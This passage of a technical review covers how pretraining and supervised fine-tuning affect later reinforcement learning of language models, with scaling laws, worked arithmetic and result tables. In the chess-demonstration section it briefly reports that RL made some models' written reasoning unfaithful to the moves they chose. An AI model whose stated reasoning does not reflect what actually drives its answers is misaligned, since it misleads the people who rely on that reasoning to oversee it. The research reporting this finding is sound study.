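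The slope, B, rose with the number of pretraining tokens, and its correlation with log tokens was 0.84. Larger models also improved slightly faster for the same number of tokens, so in the law, B is a weighted sum of log tokens and log parameters, with the larger weight on tokens. When the team refitted the law, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many tokens raised B by 0.016 to 0.019, which means the model gained nearly two percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

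The slope is harder to interpret than the level because it depends on which part of the curve a run covers. On an S-shaped curve that rises from R₀ to a ceiling A, the slope at score R is proportional to

(R − R₀) · (A − R) / (A − R₀)

If R₀ is 0.1 and A is 0.9, the slope at a score of 0.15 or 0.85 is less than a quarter of the slope at 0.5, so a run can look slow if it is very short or close to the ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and longer-pretrained models had low slopes because they were close to the ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore describe the link between pretraining tokens and slope as a local trend on unsaturated benchmarks. They could estimate the ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model, where it ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss.

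To test the law, they predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was 0.010 when they used the measured pretraining loss and 0.019 when they estimated the loss from model size and token count. When they predicted all of the largest model's runs from those of the smaller models, the error was 0.048, which is a fairer guide to how well the law extrapolates. The SFT code also mistakenly left out an adjustment for longer inputs, which may have affected the smaller models in particular. Adding it back improved their SFT scores.

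The law also implies diminishing returns. Each doubling of the pretraining data lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the score after RL rises by less too. Shen and colleagues suggest that this explains why *EvoLM* (2025), an earlier study of several training stages, found that gains levelled off as pretraining and RL compute grew.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

With a fixed compute budget, longer pretraining gives RL a better start but leaves less compute for it. In the actual runs, the best split gave RL a larger share of compute as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% along the line of best results. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker initial policy.

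To cover more combinations, Shen and colleagues joined their law to a formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size and token count, then searched for the best combination at each budget. The optimal RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. The predicted score changes little near the optimum, but the upward trend held when the team also considered all splits with nearly optimal scores.

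These shares count arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time in the two stages. RL spends much of its time generating answers token by token.

The trend may not continue at larger budgets. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a simplified system in which the best RL share can rise and then fall as the budget grows. A linear network first learns features from unlabelled data, and a second network uses them to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT provides a label for each decision, though some labels are wrong, while RL gives a reward only if every decision is right. Noisier labels shift the best split towards RL.

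Patel and colleagues' model also suggests why pretraining might set the level that RL reaches. With limited pretraining data, the learned features miss part of the information needed for the task, and no later training can recover it. The smallest possible error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pretraining examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The limit is this strict partly because the model's features stay fixed after pretraining, whereas SFT and RL can change the features of a real language model.

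### Why pass@16 depends more on pretraining

RL raised pass@1 in all the chess runs. It also raised pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, sharply at first and then slowly, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and in some runs it fell slightly. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL.

A made-up example with one easy and one hard puzzle shows how this can happen.

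| | Success rate, easy puzzle | Success rate, hard puzzle | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| After RL | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| After more pretraining instead | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

At least one of sixteen samples already solves the easy puzzle almost every time, so doubling its success rate adds nearly nothing to pass@16. The change in average pass@16 therefore depends mostly on the hard puzzle, which the model solves less often after RL. In this example, more pretraining raises pass@1 less than RL does, but it makes the rare solution to the hard puzzle more frequent.

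Measurements taken after SFT and before RL support this. Pretraining loss explained 77% of the variation in pass@1 across the 36 checkpoints and 89% of the variation in pass@16. This fits the earlier result that likelihood training improves coverage, although the chess experiment measured coverage only through pass@k.

### What RL does to individual moves

Chess has few legal moves in each position, so Shen and colleagues could examine how RL changed the probability of every legal move in a 50-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens. For each puzzle, they sampled 128 reasoning traces and averaged the resulting move probabilities. They compared the policy after SFT with those at several points in RL, up to step 750.

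On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the three most probable moves after SFT, and RL made it more probable. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. In some positions, RL raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three, while a wrong move that was initially the most probable gained probability. Both changes can occur in the same position. On one hard puzzle, RL made the correct move the most probable, but a wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

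They also tested whether RL merely sharpens the policy, which would mean raising every move's probability to the same power α and rescaling. With α = 1.35, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can't make a rare correct move the most likely one. At step 750 the best-fitting single α was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the measured difference between the SFT and RL policies. The best α also varied widely across positions.

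A correct move with a probability just under 5% is rare but can still be sampled. At 4%, it appears in about 28% of groups of eight samples, the group size in these runs. Full successes would be less frequent, because the reward also requires the rest of the solution to be right.

RL also led the models to consider more and better candidate moves in their reasoning traces, but they did not search further ahead and still seldom found long solutions.

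### The check on mathematical text

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, applied the same SFT on worked solutions to each, and ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

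This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess. But all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run of one model, in which the loss fell as the tokens increased, so the check can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more data. Most of the pretraining text was mathematical, so the check also doesn't show how much general web text would help RL on mathematics.

### Rare long demonstrations

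Two corpora of the same size can prepare a model very differently for RL. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied corpora in which a small share of the answers include intermediate steps. Their main task was to decide whether a string of d bits has an even or odd number of ones (its parity). A long answer gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all d bits. A short answer gives only the final parity.

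Long answers are easy to learn because each step depends only on the previous parity and one more bit. Short answers require the model to combine all the bits at once, which probably takes a number of examples exponential in d. A model trained on the mixture therefore soon learns to write correct long answers, while its short answers remain guesses that are right half the time. If a share p of the training answers are long, the model also produces long answers with probability p, and its accuracy when sampled is

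p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, its accuracy can stay at 50%. Every long answer begins with the parity of the first bit, and so do half of the short answers, by chance. The first token is therefore this parity with probability (1 + p)/2. Given that token, the answer continues with probability

p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This exceeds ½ only if p is greater than 1/3. When p is below 1/3, greedy decoding stops after one token and returns a guess, even though the model has learned to write the long answer.

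RL can correct this quickly. Suppose each round samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. If a share p of the sampled answers are long, all of those are correct, and half of the short ones are correct by luck, then the new share of long answers is 2p/(1 + p). This doubles the odds of a long answer each round, so a share of 5% grows to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. After those four rounds, greedy decoding gives long, correct answers. Starting from 0.1%, this takes nine rounds.

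Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified linear model. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but each round needs enough samples to include some long answers. The whole procedure is efficient unless the share of long demonstrations is exponentially small in d.

Transformers showed the same behaviour. With 50 bits and 25% long answers, pretraining on about 10 million sequences left greedy accuracy near 50%. GRPO then raised accuracy rapidly with a tiny fraction as many additional samples. When RL started too early in pretraining, it could fail even though the answers grew longer, because longer answers help only once the model has learned the individual steps.

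The same limit appeared in multiplication. When the numbers had five digits and a quarter of the examples showed the working, greedy accuracy was close to zero after pretraining and rose quickly under RL. When the numbers had seven digits and a tenth of the examples showed the working, none of three pretraining runs learned the long method, and RL failed as well. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B was first fine-tuned with SFT on solutions, only 5% of which showed their working. RL then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on full solutions.

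These results make it harder to judge a base model by its benchmark scores. In the parity task, extra pretraining did not improve accuracy under greedy decoding, yet it determined whether later RL worked. Measuring accuracy under sampling would have revealed the difference, because it rises from 50% to (1 + p)/2 as the model learns the long answers. The result depends on the rare demonstrations being correct, and it provides little evidence about tasks whose worked solutions never appear in the corpus.

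### How much exposure does RL need?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied the pretraining mixture in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. Each problem had a known number of operations and a setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

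In one experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in a common setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a rare one. RL then used equal amounts of both settings, at all levels of difficulty. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill of combining many operations to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on 20-operation problems. The model could already combine many operations, so it needed only basic exposure to the rare setting.

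In this corpus, 1% is about 100 million tokens and 0.1% is about 10 million. The team didn't vary the corpus size, so the 1% figure may reflect an absolute amount of data as much as a share. The parity analysis suggests that both matter, because a model needs enough examples to learn a skill, and those examples must make up a large enough share of the corpus for the model to produce the skill often when sampled. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which ran RL on early checkpoints, likewise found that targeted pretraining data mattered more than model size.

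The difficulty of the RL problems also matters. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. On problems with more than 10 operations, pass@128 rose when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. This helps explain the mixed pass@16 results in chess, which are averaged over several levels of difficulty.

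Developers can also add suitable data during midtraining. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between midtraining and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Using 20% of the budget for RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems in that range, but using 80% did better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The best RL share, like the one in the chess extrapolation, therefore depends on which problems the developers want the model to solve.

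There is less evidence about midtraining before RL in larger models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in a short test on software tasks, a midtrained model led by about two percentage points after SFT and kept that lead through 20 RL steps. A run this short can't show whether midtraining increases the gain from RL itself.

### When more pretraining makes a model harder to tune

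In the chess and mathematics experiments, more pretraining led to better results after RL. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where it led to worse results after SFT. They applied the same instruction tuning to several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a question-answering benchmark. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

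Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to growing sensitivity: the same change to a model's parameters does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this, they trained small models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. The noise increased the loss more in models trained on more tokens. Past a certain amount of pretraining, this increase outweighed the improvement in the base model.

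Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how the two effects compete. The network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the pretraining loss by s², but later noise can then disturb that feature, which adds at least c · s to the expected loss, where c depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise. Learning a feature weaker than c therefore increases the expected loss after noise. If c is 0.5, for example, learning a feature of strength 0.25 lowers the pretraining loss by 0.0625, but the noise then adds at least 0.125.

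The small models responded to fine-tuning on code, mathematics and classification much as they had to random noise. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well. For some new tasks, performance on the task itself eventually got worse with more pretraining, even with a learning rate chosen for that task.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) suggest that the direct cause may be the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, rather than the number of tokens. They found that lowering the rate makes a model sharper, meaning that small changes to its parameters alter its predictions more. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Both sharpness and forgetting after SFT rose suddenly when the rate began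 to fall.

The timing in SmolLM3 is suggestive, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that longer pretraining increased the damage. But longer runs with gradual decay also spend more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations could be partly right.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that SFT does less damage when training changes gradually from pretraining to instruction tuning, or when some of the pretraining data stay in the mixture.

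These findings are compatible with the chess law because they cover a different range of pretraining data and use a different test. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, while the mathematics check on a model of similar size stopped at 200 billion. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the onset probably depends on model size. They also measured instruction following and general knowledge after SFT, whereas Shen and colleagues measured success on the task used for RL training.

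The overtraining results limit how far we can extend the law, which predicts the score after RL from pretraining loss. At some point, a lower loss may come with a model that is easier to damage. Springer and colleagues left RL to future work, so their experiments don't show whether overtraining hurts RL in the same way as it hurts SFT.

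## How much training on demonstrations should come before reinforcement learning?

A little SFT can be enough to get RL started. On one question-answering task, Razin and colleagues needed demonstrations for only 1% of their prompts. But getting the best model after RL may require a different amount of SFT, and two large studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much. One team recommends a very large set of demonstrations and SFT until the loss stops falling, while the other found that longer SFT can make the final model worse.

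### Splitting the final score in two

Ding, Chen and colleagues (*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They compared sets of about 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 solutions, then ran RL with a 0-or-1 reward on about 62,000 problems. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

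They fitted an S-shaped curve to the score during RL:

score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

S is the score after SFT, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited RL compute. C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which RL has achieved half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. More SFT usually raises S, but it can also shrink the total gain from RL, A − S, so the SFT score alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

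With the largest set, S reached 77.3 and the fitted ceiling A was 84.0, leaving 6.7 points for RL to gain. The ceiling is an extrapolation, and a run has to continue far past C_mid to determine it precisely. If B were 1, for example, the score would be 82.3 at three times C_mid and 83.3 at nine times.

### Starting RL early or late

Ding and colleagues tracked the likelihood loss on 199 held-out solutions to decide when to switch from SFT to RL. They treated SFT as having levelled off once this loss was within 2% of its minimum. With the largest set, the fitted ceiling was 80.7 when RL started before that point and 84.0 when it started after SFT had levelled off, which took ten times as much SFT compute.

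Judging by the number of steps and the batch size, even the early start came after SFT on about 370,000 demonstrations, a little under half of the set. The later start came after about four passes through the whole set. The experiment therefore compares a large amount of SFT with a very large one, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a little SFT can get RL started.

Longer SFT also helped on science questions, which were not part of the training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, the model scored 51.0 when RL followed a very short SFT phase and 57.0 when RL followed a long one. SFT alone accounted for almost all of the 57.0.

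SFT can also go on too long. After about 31 passes through a set of 102,000 easy solutions, the held-out loss rose more than 10% above its minimum and the remaining RL gain collapsed. But the ceiling on this set was highest when the loss was 2% to 10% above its minimum.

### More demonstrations or harder ones

Ding and colleagues conclude that the number of demonstrations matters most, followed by how difficult they are. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B support this less clearly than their summary suggests. The table gives the SFT score for each set of demonstrations and the remaining RL gain averaged over several SFT checkpoints.

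| Demonstrations | Score after SFT | Average remaining RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.1 | 4.9 |
| 102,000, mixed difficulty | 74.8 | 3.6 |
| 889,000 | 77.3 | 7.3 |

Going from 1,000 to 102,000 demonstrations raised the SFT score by less than a point, and the average remaining gain fell. The case for using more demonstrations with this model depends mostly on the largest set. Training on the smallest set brought the model to 74.1 with about 1/76 of the compute it took to reach the same score with the largest set.

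The variety of examples may matter more than the total amount of training. The early checkpoint from the largest set was trained on about 370,000 different solutions, none more than once, and its fitted ceiling was 80.7. Checkpoints from the mixed set of 102,000 solutions had an average ceiling of 78.2, although some were trained on more than twice as many examples as that early checkpoint, counting repeats.

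To study the effect of difficulty, the team compared SFT on three sets of 102,000 examples each. The average score after SFT was 73.5 for the easy set, 74.6 for the mixed set and 75.4 for the hard set. But the hard solutions were almost four times as long as the easy ones, so training on the hard set also meant training on much more text.

The amount of demonstration data had a much larger effect on Llama3.2-3B, a smaller general model that could solve almost none of the problems. These scores were measured rather than extrapolated, in runs of up to 200 RL steps.

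| Demonstrations | Score before RL | Best score with RL | Lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.0 | – |
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 0.71 |
| 102,000, easy | 52.4 | 53.9 | 0.59 |
| 102,000, hard | 55.6 | 56.4 | 0.50 |
| 889,000 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 0.44 |

RL alone achieved almost nothing, as we would expect for a model that so rarely succeeds. But RL also added less than a point after SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, when the model already solved about a quarter of the test problems. So SFT taught the model most of what it learned, beyond supplying the first successes for RL to reinforce.

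DeepSeek-R1 wrote the demonstrations, and each additional solution passes on some of its ability. These experiments therefore don't separate the effect of more demonstrations from that of more distillation from a stronger model. Demonstrations from a teacher no stronger than the student might stop helping much sooner.

### One stage or two

Some methods train on demonstrations and rewards together instead of running SFT first. Limozin and colleagues compared these methods with the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same 46,000 problems for every method, and found that the usual sequence did better on mathematics. Ding and colleagues had already compared the two approaches, with a much larger set of demonstrations for SFT.

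Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, RL alone and two of the mixed methods rose quickly to about 71.5 while SFT was still at 69.8. One of the two mixed methods, LUFFY, adds a demonstration to each group of sampled answers. All three methods then slowed, with fitted ceilings of 74.3 for RL alone and 72.7 for LUFFY. SFT improved more slowly but reached 76.9, and RL after SFT reached 78.1. The 78.1 is a measured score from a slightly simpler RL method than the one with the fitted ceiling of 84.0.

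The comparison is uneven because SFT used all 889,000 demonstrations, while the mixed methods used about 37,000. But Ding and colleagues report that the mixed methods did worse when trained on the full set. Together, the two studies suggest that the usual sequence does better with equal data and can also make use of more data.

A mixed method could also replace ordinary RL after a proper SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues did not test this, but Ding and colleagues did and found that ordinary RL still did best. One mixed method, SRFT, failed to converge reliably. Mixed methods did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining had emphasised mathematics. On that model, UPT, which uses demonstrations only for prompts on which the model does poorly, learned faster than the other RL methods. On the general Qwen2.5-7B, UPT did worse than plain GRPO.

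Good SFT can also shorten the RL stage. After SFT, Limozin and colleagues reached an average of 55.6 on mathematics with 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate, compared with 57.0 after the full 500 steps. SFT and the 50 RL steps together used about 55% as much compute as LUFFY.

The number of demonstrations is only a rough measure of how much SFT a model has had. When Limozin and colleagues kept the same data but reproduced another team's SFT settings, the score after SFT fell from 53.8 to 48.3. Those settings had a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large.

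### When a higher SFT score leads to a worse result

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that the best model after SFT is also the best after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

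Repeating the demonstrations was one reason a higher score after SFT didn't always lead to a higher score after RL. Eight passes through a set of demonstrations gave a higher SFT score than two passes, but a visibly lower score after RL. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, while the score after RL stopped improving after two. In another comparison on Llama, training on demonstrations without repeats gave a score about 5% lower after SFT but about 6% higher after RL.

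A little repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, models trained on half of the examples twice did better than models trained on all of them once, both before and after RL.

The length of the demonstrations had a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and its SFT score rises fast. But after RL, models trained on the shortest solutions often did worse than models trained on a random selection. Short solutions may teach too little of the longer reasoning that hard problems need.

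The clearest failure involved Qwen3-4B-Base. SFT raised its score substantially, but with most choices of demonstrations, it scored lower after RL than the same base model trained with RL alone. Two exceptions were SFT on the longest demonstrations and SFT on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest, which gave the best final Qwen3 results in the study.

### Predicting the result before running RL

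Each of these RL runs took up to five days, so Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that could identify a good starting point in advance. They found two, the likelihood loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@k at large k.

Held-out loss helps detect excessive repetition. As the model trains repeatedly on the same examples, its accuracy may keep improving while its loss on new demonstrations rises. One likely reason is that the model gives more probability to the few solutions it has memorised and less to other valid ones. Accuracy measured from single samples can miss this drop in variety.

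Pass@1 also doesn't measure how many of the problems a model can solve at all. Suppose Model A solves half of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the others, while Model B solves every problem with probability 0.25. Model A has the higher pass@1 (0.30 versus 0.25), but its pass@64 is only 0.50, while Model B's is almost 1. RL that starts from Model B can therefore reinforce successes on every problem, but RL that starts from Model A can do so on only half of them.

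The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the score after RL. The models in the first two rows differed in how many demonstrations they were trained on and how many times they were trained on each, while those in the last two rows differed in which demonstrations were used.

| Models compared | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount and repetition | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
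| Mistral, amount and repetition | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Both measurements ranked the models better than the SFT score did, though each row covers only 10 to 17 SFT models. Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute to measure, because the team sampled 256 answers to each problem.

Kang and colleagues did not use held-out loss to compare different kinds of demonstrations. If each model is tested on examples like its own training data, one model's loss may be lower only because its examples are easier to predict. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model on the same 199 solutions. Across their demonstration sets, the lowest held-out loss had a correlation of −0.92 with the fitted ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.96 with the best score for Llama3.2-3B. The 1,000-example set came from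 a separate collection, so differences in style could still raise its loss.

### How far the two studies agree

Held-out loss closely tracked the final result in both studies, but only Kang and colleagues showed that it was a better guide than the SFT score. In the Llama3.2-3B results of Ding and colleagues, the SFT score ranks the sets of demonstrations just as well. Held-out loss also helps to explain why the two teams seem to disagree about repetition. On Llama3.2-3B, Ding and colleagues found that held-out loss was lowest after two passes through the 1,000 demonstrations, nine passes through each set of 102,000, and almost eight passes through the 889,000. The best number of passes by this measure therefore varies between sets. Held-out loss also rose in the models that Kang and colleagues damaged by repetition.

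The studies also started from different kinds of models. Ding and colleagues used base models, while the Llama and Mistral models in the other study had already been instruction-tuned, and further SFT can disturb the useful behaviour such models already have. This doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B-Base, which is a base model. Its pretraining may have included enough worked reasoning that it gained little from most of the additional demonstrations.

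These results probably mean that more varied demonstrations help when the model still has much to learn from them, and that held-out loss shows when repeating them has stopped helping. Both teams studied only mathematics, so this may not hold for other tasks.

### A theory that favours small, hard sets

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) analyze a simplified model in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* and reach a different conclusion. They find that SFT works best with a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, while RL needs a large set of examples that aren't too hard.

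The model is a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Each prompt lists inputs x and outputs y = w·x, and the model has to estimate the vector w. SFT supervises every intermediate estimate of w, while the paper's version of RL supervises only the final one and uses no sampling or policy gradients.

The inputs vary more along some directions than others, and pretraining covers some directions poorly. For very long prompts, the model's first estimate of w along a direction is v·s times the true value, where s is the variance of the inputs along that direction and v is a learned weight for it. The squared error is therefore proportional to (1 − v·s)². Pretraining sets v to 1/s for the variance in the pretraining data. SFT trains the first step to cover a fraction η of the distance to w, so it sets v to η/s for the variance in the SFT data.

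With η = 0.5, SFT can affect two directions in opposite ways:

| Direction | Variance in pretraining | Variance in the test | Error before SFT | Variance in SFT data | Error after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly covered | 0.1 | 1.1 | 100 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Well covered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 16 |

SFT corrects the weight for the poorly covered direction but also replaces a good weight for the well-covered one. Training on n prompts can change the weights along at most n directions, so a small set leaves much of the pretraining intact. The most useful examples vary mainly along the poorly covered directions, and the pretrained model also does worst on these examples.

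In simulations with 400 directions, test error fell and then rose as Javanmard and colleagues added SFT prompts. When the SFT data interfered strongly with pretraining, the error never returned to its lowest value, however many prompts they added. A small GPT-2-style network showed the same pattern on this regression task. When they supervised only the final estimate, more data continued to help.

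The same model may also explain why RL needs problems that the pretrained model can partly solve. Each step of improving the model's estimate multiplies the remaining error by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, eight steps leave 0.4% of the error. If it is 1.5, eight steps make the error 26 times larger, and the gradients become so large that training has to use tiny updates. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly places useful problems between those a given model always fails and those it always solves.

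This theory doesn't directly show how much SFT should come before RL, because Javanmard and colleagues apply each method separately to the pretrained model. Its case for small SFT sets is strongest when the demonstrations interfere with existing skills. Ding and colleagues' experiments may have involved little interference, since the demonstrations matched the target task and accuracy on science questions also rose.

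### What the demonstrations teach

Different kinds of demonstration can have very different effects, even with the same number of training tokens. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) studied this in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* by teaching chess to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model. In their main comparisons, each model received 15 million tokens of SFT and then RL on 8,000 problems.

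The best demonstrations contained little prose. One type, Best Move, gave only the strongest move in a position. Another, Best Line, gave the next four to six moves by the two players and the resulting change in a chess engine's evaluation. A third type, which described an engine's search in full sentences, made the model worse. After brief training on this type, a small test model predicted 71% of held-out tokens with more than 99.5% confidence, compared with 24% for Best Line. Most of the third type's text was stock phrases, so much of the training was on tokens that taught the model no chess.

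In longer runs, Best Move and Best Line led to similar final scores, but RL was more stable after Best Line. After Best Move training, RL also made the models' written reasoning unfaithful, meaning that the move they chose often didn't follow from the reasoning they wrote before it. Models trained on Best Line mostly kept choosing moves that matched their reasoning. The team used another language model to judge this, so the measurement is approximate.

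A plausible reason is that Best Move teaches the model to choose a move without working through what happens next. RL can then improve the choice even if the written explanation is mostly unrelated to it. Best Line trains the model to follow a sequence of moves, which it can use in its reasoning. The final score alone would not show this difference.

Unlike Kang and colleagues, Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the SFT score was a statistically significant predictor of the score after RL. The share of legal moves in the model's reasoning and the quality of that reasoning were also significant predictors. Their datasets differed greatly in how much chess a model could learn from them, which may have made the SFT score more informative than it is among models that differ mainly in how many times they were trained on the same data. They also tested only one starting model.

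### Training less on unlikely tokens

Developers can also change how strongly SFT pushes the model to imitate the demonstrations. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability before SFT. This aims to teach the model from the demonstrations while preserving more of what it had already learned.

One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the original model gave it. Another, PriFT-mass, trains on a demonstrated token only if its original probability, plus those of all other tokens that were no more likely, totals at least 0.5. Suppose the original model gave three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the demonstration uses the second token, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so SFT trains on it. If it uses the third, the total is 0.2 and SFT skips it.

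An earlier method, DFT, also weights tokens by probability but recomputes the probabilities from the model throughout SFT. A token that becomes more likely then gets more weight, which makes it more likely still. Wang and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by fixing the weights before training starts.

They compared these methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100,000 mathematics demonstrations followed by RL. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

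| SFT method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

DFT was well ahead of plain SFT before RL but behind it afterwards, another case where a higher SFT score was followed by a worse result. This could not have been predicted from pass@16 either, because DFT was slightly ahead there too. Both versions of PriFT had higher pass@1 than DFT and plain SFT before and after RL.

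Before any SFT, this model's pass@1 was 29.9, so plain SFT lowered it. The experiment didn't include RL on the original model, so it shows which SFT method worked best but not whether SFT was needed.

The reason PriFT outperforms plain SFT is also uncertain. In a separate test on medical questions, PriFT moved the model about as far from its starting point as plain SFT did, as measured by KL divergence, and much less far than DFT did. PriFT's advantage over plain SFT may therefore depend on which tokens' probabilities change rather than on how far the model moves overall. The method also has a weakness when the demonstrations contain new facts, because the original model may have considered the tokens that express them unlikely.

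### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of RL without SFT. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying RL directly to its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model already solved some of these problems, so RL had successes to reinforce. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages.

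DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on several thousand long worked solutions and then ran RL. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning demonstrations, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set, and ran a final round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and its answers were more readable, but because of the extra stages, we can't attribute the whole improvement to the first few thousand demonstrations.

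RL alone, by contrast, improved Llama3.2-3B by less than a point. This difference between models fits the advice in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, who consider SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or can't produce enough successful answers. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without SFT, although SFT may still be worthwhile for readability.

### What developers did in 2026

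Some developers now use far more SFT than any of these experiments did. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model that carries out command-line tasks, describes two SFT stages before RL, with more than 240 billion and 50 billion tokens. Together, these stages used roughly 85 times as many tokens as one pass through Ding and colleagues' largest dataset, which has about 3.4 billion. The IQuest team computed the loss only on the model's replies and tool commands, not on the user's instructions or the tools' output.

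Counting only the demonstrations in a stage labelled SFT can greatly understate how many a model saw before RL. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, for instance, trained on worked examples before RL, even though its SFT stage came last.

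## Does the initial policy limit what reinforcement learning can find?

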